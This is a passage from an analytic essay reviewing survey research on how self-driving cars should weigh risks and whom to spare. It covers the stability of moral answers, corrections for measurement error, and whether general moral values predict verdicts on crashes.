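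This doesn't rule out a cyclist weight large enough to matter. If each step changes the risks by 10%, a weight of 4/3 would move the car only about one and a half steps. The fit of Krügel and Uhl's statistical models implies that individual answers had a standard deviation of around 20 steps, so the average of 100 people has a margin of error of about plus or minus four steps. Measuring a shift of one and a half steps to within half a step would have required roughly 6,000 people for each situation.

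Some participants imagined sitting in the yellow car. They positioned it much as the others did, although every step away from the middle made a collision more likely for them. In a follow-up with 108 people, 92% knew that the middle was safest, so confusion probably doesn't explain this. Krügel and Uhl conclude that self-interest may be less of a problem in ordinary traffic than in the surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because Bonnefon's respondents became selfish only when asked what they would buy, and Krügel and Uhl never asked about buying.

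Preferences about risk may vary less between countries than preferences about whom to kill. Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, used the same yellow car with nearly 11,000 people in eight countries and found very similar results. In each country, most people considered both how likely a collision was and how bad it would be. If this is true more widely, a car designed to follow each society's preferences could cross many borders without changing how it keeps its distance.

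### Does probability × harm describe what people think?

An earlier American experiment in Krügel's dissertation tests the formula more directly. In three studies, Krügel and Uhl asked 1,011 people about choices between endangering five people and endangering one. In the study closest to real traffic, an empty self-driving car reached a narrow stretch of road with five road workers on one side and one on the other. The chance of an accident was always 1% on the side with one worker, and 1%, 0.8%, 0.5% or 0.2% on the side with five.

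When both risks were 1%, 90% of people put the single worker at risk. This share fell gradually as the risk to the group fell. The results were almost identical to those of a trolley study in which the single person was certain to die and the group's risk of death fell from 100% to 20%. At 20%, 49% still sacrificed the single person. Both options then have the same expected number of deaths (5 × 0.2 = 1), so the formula with equal weights favors neither, and the nearly even split is consistent with it. But individuals didn't all follow the formula. If they had, nearly everyone would have sacrificed the single person at every higher risk, and the share would have dropped suddenly at 20%.

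People in the experiment also made nearly the same judgments when death was certain as when it was merely possible. This is evidence against the common complaint that dilemmas about certain death reveal nothing about judgments under risk.

People depart from the formula when a car would have to leave its lane. *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019) reports two experiments with 1,638 people in total. In the first, a pedestrian appeared in front of a self-driving car. The car could brake in its lane and perhaps hit the pedestrian, or brake while swerving and perhaps hit a bystander on the pavement. The risk to the pedestrian was 20%, 50% or 80%, and the risk to the bystander was 50% or unknown.

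According to the press release, *To crash or swerve?* (2018), more than 85% wanted the car to stay in its lane, and about 70% did when the bystander's risk was unknown. People preferred staying even when both risks were 50%, which makes the two options equal under the formula. Meder and colleagues call an emergency stop in the lane a reasonable default. Davnall also recommends it, but on the grounds that swerving is more dangerous than it looks.

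Engineers could represent this default as a fixed penalty for swerving. Suppose both collisions would do the same harm, and people want the car to stay in its lane even when the risk of collision is 80% if it stays and 50% if it swerves. The penalty must then be more than 0.3 of that harm. The press release gives no separate figure for that combination. Without it, engineers can tell that people attach some penalty to swerving, but not how large it is.

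In the second experiment, people judged a car's action after learning the outcome. If the car had stayed in its lane, their views on what it should have done were much the same whether or not it hit anyone. If it had swerved, about 40% preferred swerving when nobody was hurt, but less than 20% did when someone was. A car has to act before the outcome is known, so it can't satisfy both groups. Surveys for engineers should therefore describe the risks but not the outcome.

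People care about more than the size of the harm. In another study in Krügel's dissertation, 1,138 Americans considered a choice between two risky manoeuvres. In some versions, the car would stop, call the police and record the accident after a collision in one manoeuvre but not the other. Although accidents were fatal in every case, this difference changed which manoeuvre people preferred. A planner that added up only probability and harm would not account for that preference.

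### Character, rules and outcomes

A research group at North Carolina State University has tried to separate these other considerations in everyday scenes where nobody dies. Its model has three parts: the agent (the driver's character and intentions), the deed (whether the driver follows traffic rules), and the consequence (how the trip turns out).

Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025), in *Morality on the road*, tested the model on 274 people with at least a master's degree in philosophy. Each read two short stories. In one, a caring or abusive parent rushing a child to school reaches a yellow light and either stops or speeds up. The child then either arrives on time or misses school because of a minor accident. In the other, a man who is kind or hostile to a stray dog drives a cat to the vet and either obeys the rules or ignores a stop sign. Participants rated the driver's action from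 1 (not at all acceptable) to 10 (completely acceptable).

Following the rules raised the rating by 2.73 points, good character by about 2.1 and a good outcome by 1.08. The effect of a good outcome also depended on the driver's character, adding about two points for a good driver but less than one for a bad driver. The statistical model explained only about 8% of the variation in ratings for the cat story, compared with about half for the school run, so the clearest results come from a single story about a yellow light.

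Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), in *Goodness behind a wheel*, then presented slightly adapted versions of both stories to 457 ethicists who had submitted work to a bioethics journal. About half read the stories, and the others watched them as computer-generated videos. The table shows how much each part raised the rating.

| | Text | Video | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good character | +1.06 | +3.72 | +2.39 |
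| Following the rules | −1.37 | +1.66 | +0.14 |
| Good outcome | +1.97 | +0.13 | +1.05 |

People who read that a driver had followed the rules approved less than people who read that the driver had broken them. Among people who watched the videos, those who saw the driver follow the rules approved more. The combined figure of +0.14 is close to zero only because these two large effects cancel out. The outcome mattered a lot to people who read the text but hardly at all to those who watched the videos.

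Cecchini and colleagues suggest that readers may have seen the violations as trivial or imagined circumstances that excused them, but they admit that they have no compelling explanation. The videos opened with scenes of a parent abusing a child and a man being violent to a dog, which may have distracted viewers from the minor accidents at the end. That could explain why the outcome hardly mattered on video, but not why readers preferred drivers who broke the rules.

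In the 2025 study, philosophers who read nearly the same stories rated rule-following 2.73 points higher than rule-breaking, so the two results differ by about four points on a ten-point scale. Not all bioethicists are philosophers, but it is hard to believe that the two groups disagree this much about yellow lights. Mislabeled text conditions would produce the same reversal, and that possibility is worth ruling out before anyone looks for a psychological cause. Until somebody repeats the text version, engineers can't tell from these two studies whether readers approve of minor rule-breaking.

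The format of a scenario matters much more for ordinary driving than it did for crashes, where people spared the young about as often in text as in virtual reality. Both formats make the stakes obvious when the choice is between two victims, but a story about a school run contains many details, and the format affects which ones people notice.

#### Moral theories

Both studies also asked participants about their moral principles, to see whether people who care about rules, for instance, give more weight to rule-following on the road. No such pattern appeared among the philosophers or the ethicists. Cecchini and colleagues take this as a sign that people with different moral theories agree about everyday driving, which would make it easier to program a car that most of them accept.

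The evidence for this is weak, because neither study measured the theories well. In the 2026 study, the researchers compared each person's scores for the three theories with those of the other participants and assigned the person to the theory on which they stood out most. This method divides almost any sample into three groups of similar size, in this case 149 deontologists, 146 virtue ethicists (who judge acts by the character behind them) and 142 consequentialists (who judge acts by their outcomes). Someone in the last group may therefore not be a consequentialist. In the 2025 study, the group labelled virtue ethicists scored nearly as high on utilitarianism (5.93 out of 7) as on virtue ethics (6.02). If the labels don't separate people who think differently, we would expect the groups to make similar judgments. These results don't show whether better measures of general values could predict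 judgments about cars.

#### Students in a 360-degree cinema

In their second study, Cecchini and colleagues used eight projectors to surround 146 students, none trained in moral philosophy, with the scenes. They added three stories: a man taking his pregnant wife to hospital who encounters a cow on the road, a driver who must let an ambulance pass on a mountain road, and a fire marshal dealing with a riot. Each student judged 15 scenes.

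Character again had by far the largest effect. When the students rated how acceptable the driver's behaviour was to them personally, a good driver scored 3.27 points higher than a bad one. Following the rules added 0.88 points and a good outcome 0.73. Their ratings of how acceptable the behaviour was for society were about half a point lower on average, so the students seem to have thought society was stricter than they were. A relativist should use the personal ratings, because the majority's belief consists of what its members believe, not what they guess about each other.

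Students classed as deontologists seemed to approve of rule-breaking slightly more than of rule-following, by 0.39 points. The design may have produced this result, because the researchers left out the scenes in which all three parts were good or all three were bad. In the six remaining combinations, two out of three rule-following drivers had a bad character, compared with one out of three rule-breakers. A simple comparison of the averages would therefore make rule-following look worse than it is. The main figures avoid this problem because their statistical model includes all three parts at once.

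#### From human drivers to cars

All of these scenes show human drivers. The largest effect in both of Cecchini and colleagues' studies came from the driver's character, such as whether the driver abused children or hated dogs. A self-driving car has no such traits, so engineers can't use this result directly. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that a car could show something like good character by braking gently and being courteous at junctions, but they haven't tested whether people see it that way. The findings about outcomes are also of little use, since the participants knew how each trip had ended. Pflanzer and colleagues acknowledge that people may blame an unlucky driver more than a lucky one who took the same risk.

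The remaining factor, rule-following, is one a planner could use. Suppose the car in the earlier example has to cross a solid line to pass the cyclist wide. If the cyclist counts double, passing close scores 9 and passing wide scores 7. The car picks the lower score, so it passes wide unless breaking the rule adds more than 2. The ethicists who watched the videos and the students would probably add something. The ethicists who read the stories would, if anything, subtract something. But none of the ethicists judged a case like this one. The drivers they judged sped up at a yellow light or ignored a stop sign, which made nobody safer, while the car would cross the line to protect the cyclist.

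## Asking the same person twice

In most of the surveys described so far, each person answered each question only once. If someone would save the boy on Monday and the adult on Friday, such a survey records only their answer on the day they took it.

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked people the same questions up to ten times in two weeks. Participants chose which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney; none of the questions were about cars. In the first study, the patients differed in how many decades of life they would gain, how many children depended on them, how much they drank and how many serious crimes they had committed. The second study used life years, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, working hours and obesity. Each session had 60 questions, including six pairs of patients that appeared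 every time. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and reordered their features to make the repeated pairs harder to recognise.

For the pairs meant to be easy, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. They did so 86% to 88% of the time for the three controversial pairs in the second study, and 90% of the time for the only pair in the first study that really divided people. Boerstler and colleagues write that people departed from their usual answer around 10% to 18% of the time, although their tables show 10% to 14% for the pairs that divided participants. Only five of the 52 people in the second study always gave their usual answer.

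Haste doesn't seem to explain why people change their answers. On one controversial pair, people took an average of 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they didn't. They also changed their answers more often when their other choices implied that they gave both patients nearly the same priority. This is a problem for engineers, who need surveys for close cases more than for obvious ones, such as whether to lose one life or five.

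### From kidneys to crashes

Boerstler and colleagues warn that questions about self-driving cars might give very different results. As in the Moral Machine, their participants chose between two individuals with different features, but these were kidney patients, and neither was in the path of a car that would have to swerve. The samples were also small. The researchers recruited 30 and 82 people and analysed only the 19 and 52 who answered at least half the questions. People who stick with hundreds of questions about kidneys probably answer more carefully than visitors to a viral website.

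In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) used dilemmas closer to crashes, in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five. They asked 288 people, nearly all British, about six such dilemmas and repeated the questions six to eight days later. On average, 14% of answers moved from one side of a seven-point scale to the other, and the share ranged from 8% to 20% depending on the dilemma.

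This 14% and the 14% in the kidney study measure different things. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong compared a person's answers on two occasions, while Boerstler and colleagues counted departures from a person's usual answer. Someone who departs from her usual answer 14% of the time will give different answers on two occasions about 24% of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86).

### What random errors do to a majority

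Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, show how to correct a survey for such instability. Suppose everyone has a fixed belief and each answer has the same probability *e* of being the opposite of it. A person's two answers differ when exactly one of them is wrong, so the share of people who give different answers is

d = 2e(1 − e).

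If d is 14%, e is about 7.6%. The share *o* that a survey observes and the true share *t* are then related by

o = t(1 − e) + (1 − t)e, which gives t = (o − e) / (1 − 2e).

An observed majority of 60% therefore reflects a true majority of (0.60 − 0.076) / 0.848, or about 62%. With the kidney study's error rate of 14%, the true majority would be 64%. Errors of this kind pull every result towards 50%, but they can't turn a majority into a minority except by chance in a particular sample.

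Errors may be more common in surveys like the Moral Machine. Clayton and colleagues repeated eight published political surveys that used conjoint analysis and asked each person the first question again a few moments later. On average, only 77% of the answers matched, which implies an error rate of about 13%. If Moral Machine users were equally unreliable, the true effect of youth would be 0.49 / (1 − 2 × 0.13), or about 0.67, and people would want to spare the younger group 83% of the time instead of 75%. The other eight effects would grow by the same factor, so the ranking of all nine wouldn't change.

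Comparisons between countries are more easily distorted. Suppose the true effect of youth is 0.60 in two countries, but people answer wrongly 10% of the time in one and 18% in the other. The survey would show effects of 0.48 and 0.38. That gap is half the range across all 130 countries in the Moral Machine, and it would come entirely from the difference in error rates. Clayton and colleagues found that reliability varies between groups of respondents. When they corrected for this, about 5% of the differences between groups changed direction.

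### When the correction fails

The formula assumes that mistakes are equally common on both sides. Suppose 52 out of 100 people would save the boy, but he is easy to mistake for a man in the picture. His supporters might then answer wrongly 12% of the time, while people who decide by the crossing signal do so only 3% of the time. The survey would show 47% for the boy, so random errors would have reversed the majority. About 14% of people would still change their answer the second time, as in the first example, and the correction would move the result slightly further from the true 52%. With a third round of questions, researchers could estimate the two error rates separately, provided that nobody's belief had changed.

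It also assumes that everyone has a belief. Boerstler and colleagues point out that some people may be indifferent and choose one patient today and the other tomorrow. If 28 out of 100 people answer at random and the rest always give the same answer, 14% of answers will again differ between two occasions. If 60 people chose the boy, 14 of them would then have picked him by chance, and only 46, fewer than half of the 100, would believe the car should save him. Letting people say that they have no view would be an easy way to find this out.

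Asking people the same question twice can't reveal a bias that affects both answers equally. If 55 out of 100 people favour the boy but the wording leads eight of them to choose the adult, the survey will show 47% support for the boy both times. Researchers can detect the bias only by giving different people different versions of the question, as Bigman and Gray did.

People may also repeat their first answer because they remember it, which would hide errors. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong changed the characters' names between sessions to make this less likely. The problem may be small in conjoint surveys, since none of Clayton and colleagues' 9,472 respondents reported noticing a repeated question.

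### Change of mind or noise?

A person who gives a new answer may have changed her mind, and a relativistic car should then take the new belief into account. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish such changes from noise. They also asked people which of two patients should get a kidney, described each patient by eight features, and analysed the answers of 404 people who had completed at least three of five sessions. People departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients.

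Keswani and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's 60 answers from each session, then compared the models' predictions for 10,000 new pairs of patients. Predictions from the same person's models tended to agree less often when the sessions were further apart. This suggests that some people had begun to decide differently, because random mistakes around fixed beliefs should reduce agreement as much after two days as after a week. But the correlation between the gap and agreement was only −0.12, so time explains very little of the disagreement.

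Some disagreement between models of the same person is unavoidable because 60 answers are too few to fit a model precisely. In their second kidney study, Boerstler and colleagues tested this with an artificial participant that always followed the same rule. Models fitted to its choices in different sessions agreed 89% of the time, compared with 80% for real people. Models of two different people agreed 73% of the time, only 7 percentage points less than models of the same person.

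Keswani and colleagues grouped their participants by whether their answers and their models were stable. The 147 people who were stable on both relied increasingly on the feature that mattered most to them. They may have worked out what they believed, or they may have become tired and stopped reading the other features. The 153 who were unstable on both kept using many features but changed how much each one mattered. An AI model trained on a person's own answers made errors 16 percentage points more often for this group than for the stable one. In three of four tests, its errors for the unstable group also increased with the number of questions since training, which constant random noise wouldn't cause.

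The researchers conclude that choices alone can't show why someone changed their answer, and that surveys need to collect people's reasons. A relativist needs those reasons too if "belief" means a considered judgment, because a change caused by boredom shouldn't count as a change in belief.

A third session allows a simpler test. If a person's belief is fixed and her first two answers differ, one of them was a mistake, and either is equally likely to be the mistake. Half of the people who switched should then switch back. If they had really changed their minds, almost all of them should keep the new answer. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong questioned 241 of their participants a third time, and the odds of switching sides were about five times as high for answers that had already switched once. They infer that the changes generally didn't last. But only 12% of all answers switched sides in that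 round, which together with the odds implies that roughly a third of the earlier switches went back. The estimate is rough because their statistical model also adjusts for differences between people and dilemmas, but it is consistent with some real changes of mind. Few of these seem to have come from reflection, since participants who said they had changed their minds after thinking about or discussing a dilemma accounted for only 19% of the first round of switches.

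### Does experience of the cars change beliefs?

Two weeks is too short to show how beliefs change as self-driving cars become common. No repeated survey seems to have followed people's moral judgments about crashes as they gained experience with the cars. The closest substitutes measure fear and trust.

The American Automobile Association (AAA) asks US drivers every year whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. Fear was beginning to fall in January 2018, according to *A Majority of U.S. Drivers Still Don't Trust Self-Driving Cars* (Korosec, 2018). *Who's Afraid of Self-Driving Cars?* reports that a year later the AAA attributed heightened fear to recent accidents, including one in which a self-driving Volvo killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. By January 2025, 61% of drivers were afraid, down from 66% the year before (FI Showroom, *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech*, 2025).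 Attitudes can therefore move by several points in a year, and in either direction.

Experience probably explains some of the changes in people's answers. *Impacts of Riding Comfort on the Attitudes of Riders, Drivers, and Pedestrians* (2023) compares the attitudes of 161 people before and after a ride in a driverless shuttle. Some groups, such as people with long commutes, became more positive after a successful ride, while an uncomfortable ride made attitudes worse. But somebody can lose her fear of the cars without changing her mind about whom they should save. Most people also have little experience with the cars. In a survey of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents in early 2026, only 5% had recently used a driverless taxi, according to *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026).

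### How often to ask, and when to change the car

The right interval between surveys depends on how fast beliefs change and how small a change the survey can detect. Suppose support for saving the boy falls by five points a year, about as fast as fear fell in the AAA's survey. With an error rate of 7.6%, the survey would show a fall of about 4.2 points. If researchers question a new random sample of 1,000 people each year, the difference between two surveys has a margin of error of about 4.4 points, so they could easily miss the change.

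Asking the same 1,000 people again works better than drawing a new sample. If 14% of them switch, the margin of error is only about 2.3 points, because people who repeat their answer add no noise to the comparison. Researchers would need new samples of about 3,600 people each time to match this. A yearly survey of the same people would usually detect a five-point change, but a survey every six months would often miss it because only 2.1 points would be visible by then. If beliefs moved by only one point a year, even the changes between yearly surveys would be mostly noise.

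Surveying the same people repeatedly creates problems too. Of the 1,227 participants who passed Keswani and colleagues' attention checks, only 132 completed all five sessions. People who stay in the group for years may think about crashes more than their neighbours do, so researchers would have to add new people regularly and compare their answers with those of existing members.

If the car follows a simple majority, a real shift in opinion should change its behavior only when support crosses 50%, so the difficult cases are those close to 50%. Suppose true support stays at 51% for years and a new sample of 1,000 people answers each year with the same 7.6% error rate. About 30% of the surveys would show a majority for the adult, and the result would differ from the previous year's in about four years out of ten. A car that followed every survey would change its choice just as often, although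 nobody had changed their mind.

Engineers could prevent most of these reversals by changing the setting only when two successive surveys put the new majority outside the margin of error. Here, support for saving the boy would have to fall below about 47% in both surveys. Engineers could also wait for a second survey after a widely reported crash, in case the reaction fades. Both precautions would delay changes to the setting. If true support fell to 49% and stayed there, the car might go on saving the boy for many years against the wishes of a small majority. On Pölzler's simple definition, the car would be doing the wrong thing each time it saved him.

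## Inferring verdicts on crashes from general values

Surveys about crashes need careful wording and good samples, and researchers have to repeat them in every society where the car drives. Pölzler's second kind of data could avoid much of this work. Social scientists already ask people in many countries about their general values, which are moral ideals, such as care or respect for authority, that aren't tied to one situation. If engineers could work out from the answers what people believe about the boy and the adult, they wouldn't have to ask about crashes.

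### Measuring values

Pölzler takes his example of such data from moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Haidt and Joseph proposed in 2004. According to the theory, all humans evolved the same few moral concerns, and cultures differ in how far they develop each one. The original five are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire measures how strongly a person holds each concern. In one part, people rate how relevant certain considerations, such as whether someone suffered emotionally, are when they decide what is right. In the other, they rate their agreement with statements such as "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue". The developers meant these statements to capture judgments in context, but *Moral foundations theory and the narrative self* objects that the statements are also general.

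Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023), in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, revised the questionnaire, partly because researchers disagreed about whether it measured the same things everywhere. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* reports that the five-part structure held across 30 societies, but a test in 27 countries found that the scores weren't comparable. The new version has 36 statements, six for each foundation, which people rate from 1 ("does not describe me at all") to 5 ("describes me extremely well"). It splits fairness into equality (equal treatment and equal outcomes) and proportionality (rewards that match merit or contribution).

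Atari and colleagues gave this version to 3,902 people in 19 countries, about 205 in each. The table shows average scores in four of those countries for the foundations that seem most relevant to the boy and the adult.

| Country | Care | Equality | Proportionality | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 4.38 | 3.56 | 4.37 | 4.18 |
| Ireland | 4.01 | 2.94 | 3.73 | 3.49 |
| Japan | 3.03 | 2.27 | 3.14 | 2.67 |
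| Mexico | 3.77 | 2.87 | 3.80 | 3.94 |

Japan had the lowest average of the 19 countries on five of the six foundations, and Egypt had the highest on five. Japanese people may hold most moral values less strongly, or they may just avoid the top of the scale. Atari and colleagues' statistical checks suggest that every foundation except purity can be compared across countries, but such checks can't detect a habit of answering all the questions cautiously.

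The World Values Survey covers far more people. Since 1981, its researchers have questioned nationally representative samples, usually of at least 1,000 adults, in more than 100 countries, with a new round roughly every five years. Most of the questions are about politics, religion, family and work, and none is about whom a car should save. A few come closer to what an engineer needs, such as whether it is ever justifiable to avoid a fare on public transport, or whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing.

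### The case for starting from values

*Responsible Autonomy* (2017) recommends identifying a society's values before setting moral rules for machines, and suggests the Moral Foundations Questionnaire as one way to judge what people would accept. The paper predicts that societies that rank their values differently will want different decisions from a self-driving car in a dilemma.

Data on general values already exist, often from better samples than the Moral Machine's. Atari and colleagues recruited people by age, gender and political orientation, and women made up close to half of most of their samples. Respondents still had to be educated enough to complete an online survey, a limitation the researchers acknowledge in PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024). The World Values Survey avoids this problem in most countries by interviewing people in person.

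Questions about values also avoid staged dilemmas, since people can say that compassion matters without choosing a victim. And because nobody wrote these questions with cars in mind, a manufacturer can't have adjusted the wording to suit itself. But most of the difficulty lies in inferring verdicts on crashes from the answers, and a manufacturer could still choose whichever inference suits it.

### From values to the boy and the adult

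Suppose a survey finds that most people in a country value care, fairness and authority. An engineer wants to infer from this whether most of them believe a self-driving car should save a boy crossing on red or an adult crossing on green.

Care gives a reason not to kill either of them. It favours the boy only if people think children are owed more care than adults. The original questionnaire included a consideration about caring for "someone weak or vulnerable", but the care statements in the revised version are about suffering, need and emotional pain, and don't distinguish a child from an adult.

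A high authority score may not mean that someone would save the adult because he obeyed the signal. People get a high score by endorsing tradition, strong leaders and obedience to parents, and someone can endorse all of these and still cross on red every day. One statement used to measure authority is "We all need to learn from our elders". Respect for elders is a different reason to save the adult, and it would apply even if the boy were crossing on green.

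Fairness could support saving either the adult or the boy. Proportionality may favour the adult because the boy broke a rule, although death would be a disproportionate penalty for that. Equality could mean giving both the same chance of survival, or saving the boy because the adult has had more years of life. Most of the equality statements are about money, so they don't show which reading people would choose.

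This problem also arises outside crashes. Van den Berg, Kroesen and Chorus (2022), in *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior*, give the example of someone whose mother needs to get to hospital. Valuing care might lead one person to speed and another to keep to the limit to avoid injuring anyone on the way.

#### Ranking the values

The questionnaire doesn't show which value people would put first when two conflict, because they can give every value the top score. Comparing average scores doesn't solve this, because a value that people hold strongly may have little to do with a particular crash.

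Suppose care favours the boy and authority favours the adult. Let *C* and *A* be a country's scores for care and authority, and let *c* and *a* be numbers for how much each value matters in this crash. A simple rule would save the boy if

*c* × *C* > *a* × *A*, which is the same as *a*/*c* < *C*/*A*.

In Atari and colleagues' 19 countries, *C*/*A* runs from 0.95 in Peru to 1.15 in Ireland. The car saves the boy in every country if *a*/*c* is below 0.95, and the adult in every country if it is above 1.15. The differences between countries matter only if *a*/*c* falls in the narrow range between, and the questionnaire doesn't measure *a*/*c*. The rule is crude, since a score of 4 doesn't mean twice as much care as a score of 2, but any rule of this kind needs numbers for how much each value matters in the crash.

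An engineer might assume that care and authority matter equally here. The car would then save the adult in Peru, Mexico and, narrowly, Colombia, and the boy in the other 16 countries. The Moral Machine's results point the other way. Its Southern cluster, which includes the Latin American countries, preferred the young more strongly than the other clusters did, and lawful pedestrians about as strongly. This doesn't prove the inference wrong, because the Moral Machine's volunteers may be unrepresentative. But to test it, researchers would have to ask a more representative sample about crashes, and the inference was meant to avoid the need for such surveys.

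#### Facts and conclusions

The verdict also depends on what people believe the facts are. Two people who both put care first may disagree because one thinks that sparing people who cross on red would encourage others to do so and lead to more deaths. They may also disagree about whether a boy of that age understands the signal.

Researchers could collect data on all of this by asking people whether children are owed special care in traffic, whether obeying a signal is a matter of respect for authority, which of these two considerations should take priority, and what they believe about jaywalking. But this would mean asking nearly as much as a crash survey does.

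An inferred verdict also shows only what people's values imply, which people don't always believe. If "belief" means what people would think after careful reflection, the verdict is more plausibly their belief, because reflection might lead them to the same conclusion. But it might also lead them to revise their values.

### How well values predict conduct

Engineers could do without these premises if people's general values predicted their verdicts on crashes anyway. Most of the available evidence, however, is about how people behave. Van den Berg and colleagues (2022) used three samples to compare Dutch people's general values with what they said they did in daily life.

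A sample of 2,320 people answered six questions about care and fairness from the original questionnaire, and reported whether they volunteered and how many hours they spent looking after others. A second sample of 1,396 people, recruited by students in May 2020, rated their loyalty to their group, reciprocity, deference and fairness, and how closely they followed the COVID-19 rules. A third sample of 2,379 people, drawn from the same panel as the first, reported how often they ate chicken and meat substitutes.

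The same researchers had earlier studied driving. In *Does morality predict aggressive driving?* (2020), Van den Berg, Kroesen and Chorus gave a 20-item version of the questionnaire to 281 Dutch drivers and asked how often they did things such as tailgating, making rude gestures, or speeding up when someone tried to overtake them. The table shows how much general values improved predictions based only on age, gender and education.

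| Reported conduct | People | Extra variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent looking after others | 2,320 | 0.1 points |
| COVID-19 hygiene | 1,396 | 1.8 points |
| Not visiting vulnerable people | 1,396 | 1.3 points |
| Social distancing | 1,396 | 2.7 points |
| Eating chicken | 2,379 | 0.0 points |
| Eating meat substitutes | 2,379 | 0.5 points |
| Speeding and rushing | 281 | 3.1 points |
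| Aggressive communication | 281 | 2.7 points |
| Obstructing other drivers | 281 | 3.2 points |

A figure of 100 points would mean that values explained all the differences between people. The largest single effect in the 2022 paper was of fairness on social distancing. A rise of one standard deviation in fairness went with a rise of 0.15 standard deviations in distancing. Values had no detectable effect on voluntary work. Among the drivers, the five foundations together didn't improve any of the three predictions by a statistically significant amount. Drivers who valued loyalty more were slightly more likely to obstruct others, which few people would have inferred from the value alone.

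Some of this weakness comes from poor measurement. The fairness and distancing scales in the COVID-19 study had reliabilities of only about 0.6, and unreliable scales make a relationship look weaker than it is. The standard correction would raise the effect from 0.15 to roughly 0.25. Van den Berg and colleagues also found only weak effects when they entered each question separately, but single questions are usually even less reliable than a scale, so this result doesn't rule out the measurement problem. Even the corrected effect would explain only about 6% of the differences between people. This is consistent with the earlier research they review, where correlations between general values and specific conduct rarely exceeded 0.2 to 0.3.

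A correlation of 0.25 is little use for predicting what one person will say. Suppose a population splits evenly between choosing the boy and choosing the adult, and an engineer guesses that everyone who scores in the top half on care will choose the boy and everyone else the adult. With that correlation, she would be right about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if she tossed a coin.

#### Conduct is not a verdict

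Van den Berg and colleagues explain the weak results with four stages between a value and an action. A driver who values care has to notice that speeding endangers other people, judge that it is wrong, decide to act on that judgment even though his favourite TV show is about to start, and then slow down. His surroundings can interrupt the process at any stage.

Someone who answers a survey about a crash goes through only the first two stages. She learns from the description that lives are at stake, and she needs no willpower to say which option is right. Values should therefore predict verdicts better than conduct. But she still has to make that judgment, and values conflict at that stage and can support more than one answer.

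Values predict other attitudes quite well. Across 30 psychological measures, such as religiosity, empathy and support for redistributing income, Atari and colleagues' revised questionnaire explained an average of 37% of the differences between people, compared with 30% for the original. However, many of these measures closely resemble the questionnaire, so it is unsurprising that, for example, people who value obedience also score high on authoritarianism. Atari and colleagues also cite research in which the original questionnaire helped to predict people's positions on divisive political issues, even after accounting for their ideology. Verdicts on a crash may be harder to predict, because few people have thought about crashes beforehand.

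A direct test would measure general values and verdicts on self-driving cars in the same people. Such studies seem to be rare. The closest are the two that asked philosophers and ethicists about human drivers, but they measured participants' moral theories too poorly to show whether values predict verdicts. A proper test wouldn't be expensive, because about 800 people would usually be enough to detect a correlation as small as 0.1.

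### From countries to people

A relativistic car follows the majority, so its engineers don't need to predict what each person believes. Individual quirks tend to cancel out in an average, so a country's values might predict its majority's verdict even if a person's values hardly predict her own. In the Moral Machine data, countries that were culturally more distant from the United States also tended to differ more from it in their crash preferences (a correlation of 0.49), which gives this idea some support.

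A prediction for any one country would still be poor. Someone who knew nothing about one of the 72 countries and placed it in the middle of the ranking would typically be off by about 21 places. Knowing its cultural distance would reduce that error only to about 18 places.

Distance also doesn't show which way countries differ. Two countries can be equally far from the United States because one gives less weight to youth than Americans do and the other gives more. Awad and colleagues' Eastern and Southern clusters differ from the Western one in opposite directions on the weight given to youth. So even a correlation of 1 wouldn't tell an engineer whether to raise or lower the weight on the boy's age.

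A correlation between countries can also be very different from the correlation between people within them. In Atari and colleagues' figures, people who valued equality were only slightly more likely than others in their country to value proportionality. The correlation within countries averaged 0.21, and in Belgium it was about zero. But the 19 country averages for the two values correlate at about 0.86. Someone who saw only those averages would think that people who want equal incomes nearly always also want hard workers to earn more. Different habits in using the rating scale could produce this pattern, because a country whose people avoid high numbers will score low on everything.

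Inferring something about individuals from group averages in this way is called the ecological fallacy. For example, people in countries with higher authority scores might be more willing to sacrifice pedestrians who cross on red, even if nobody's own respect for authority affects their verdict. Strict policing could cause both the high scores and the harsh verdicts, by teaching people to respect authority and by making jaywalking rare enough to seem reckless. If a government relaxed enforcement, verdicts on jaywalkers might soften long before people's values changed, and a car programmed from those values would not reflect the softer verdicts.

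### Uses for general values

Value surveys can help researchers decide where to ask about crashes. Atari and colleagues tested candidate statements for their questionnaire in the United States, Ecuador and China because these countries are culturally far apart. A manufacturer that can afford surveys in only ten countries could choose them the same way. If ten very different countries gave nearly the same verdict on a crash, the manufacturer would have some reason to expect that verdict elsewhere.

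The same data can show which groups a survey must include. Differences between Muslims, Christians and people without a religion accounted for about 22% of the variation in how much people valued authority in Atari and colleagues' data, but only 8% of the variation in how much they valued care. Religion and country overlap heavily in their samples, so part of this may be a difference between countries. A crash survey in a religiously mixed country should still reach every large religious group.

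General values can also help researchers spot errors in surveys about crashes. Suppose that, in a survey, people in one country give no weight to a child's age, while people in neighbouring countries with similar values give it a lot. The researchers should check the translation and the sample before anyone reprograms the car. If they find no mistake, engineers should follow the survey rather than the general values, because its respondents judged crashes directly.

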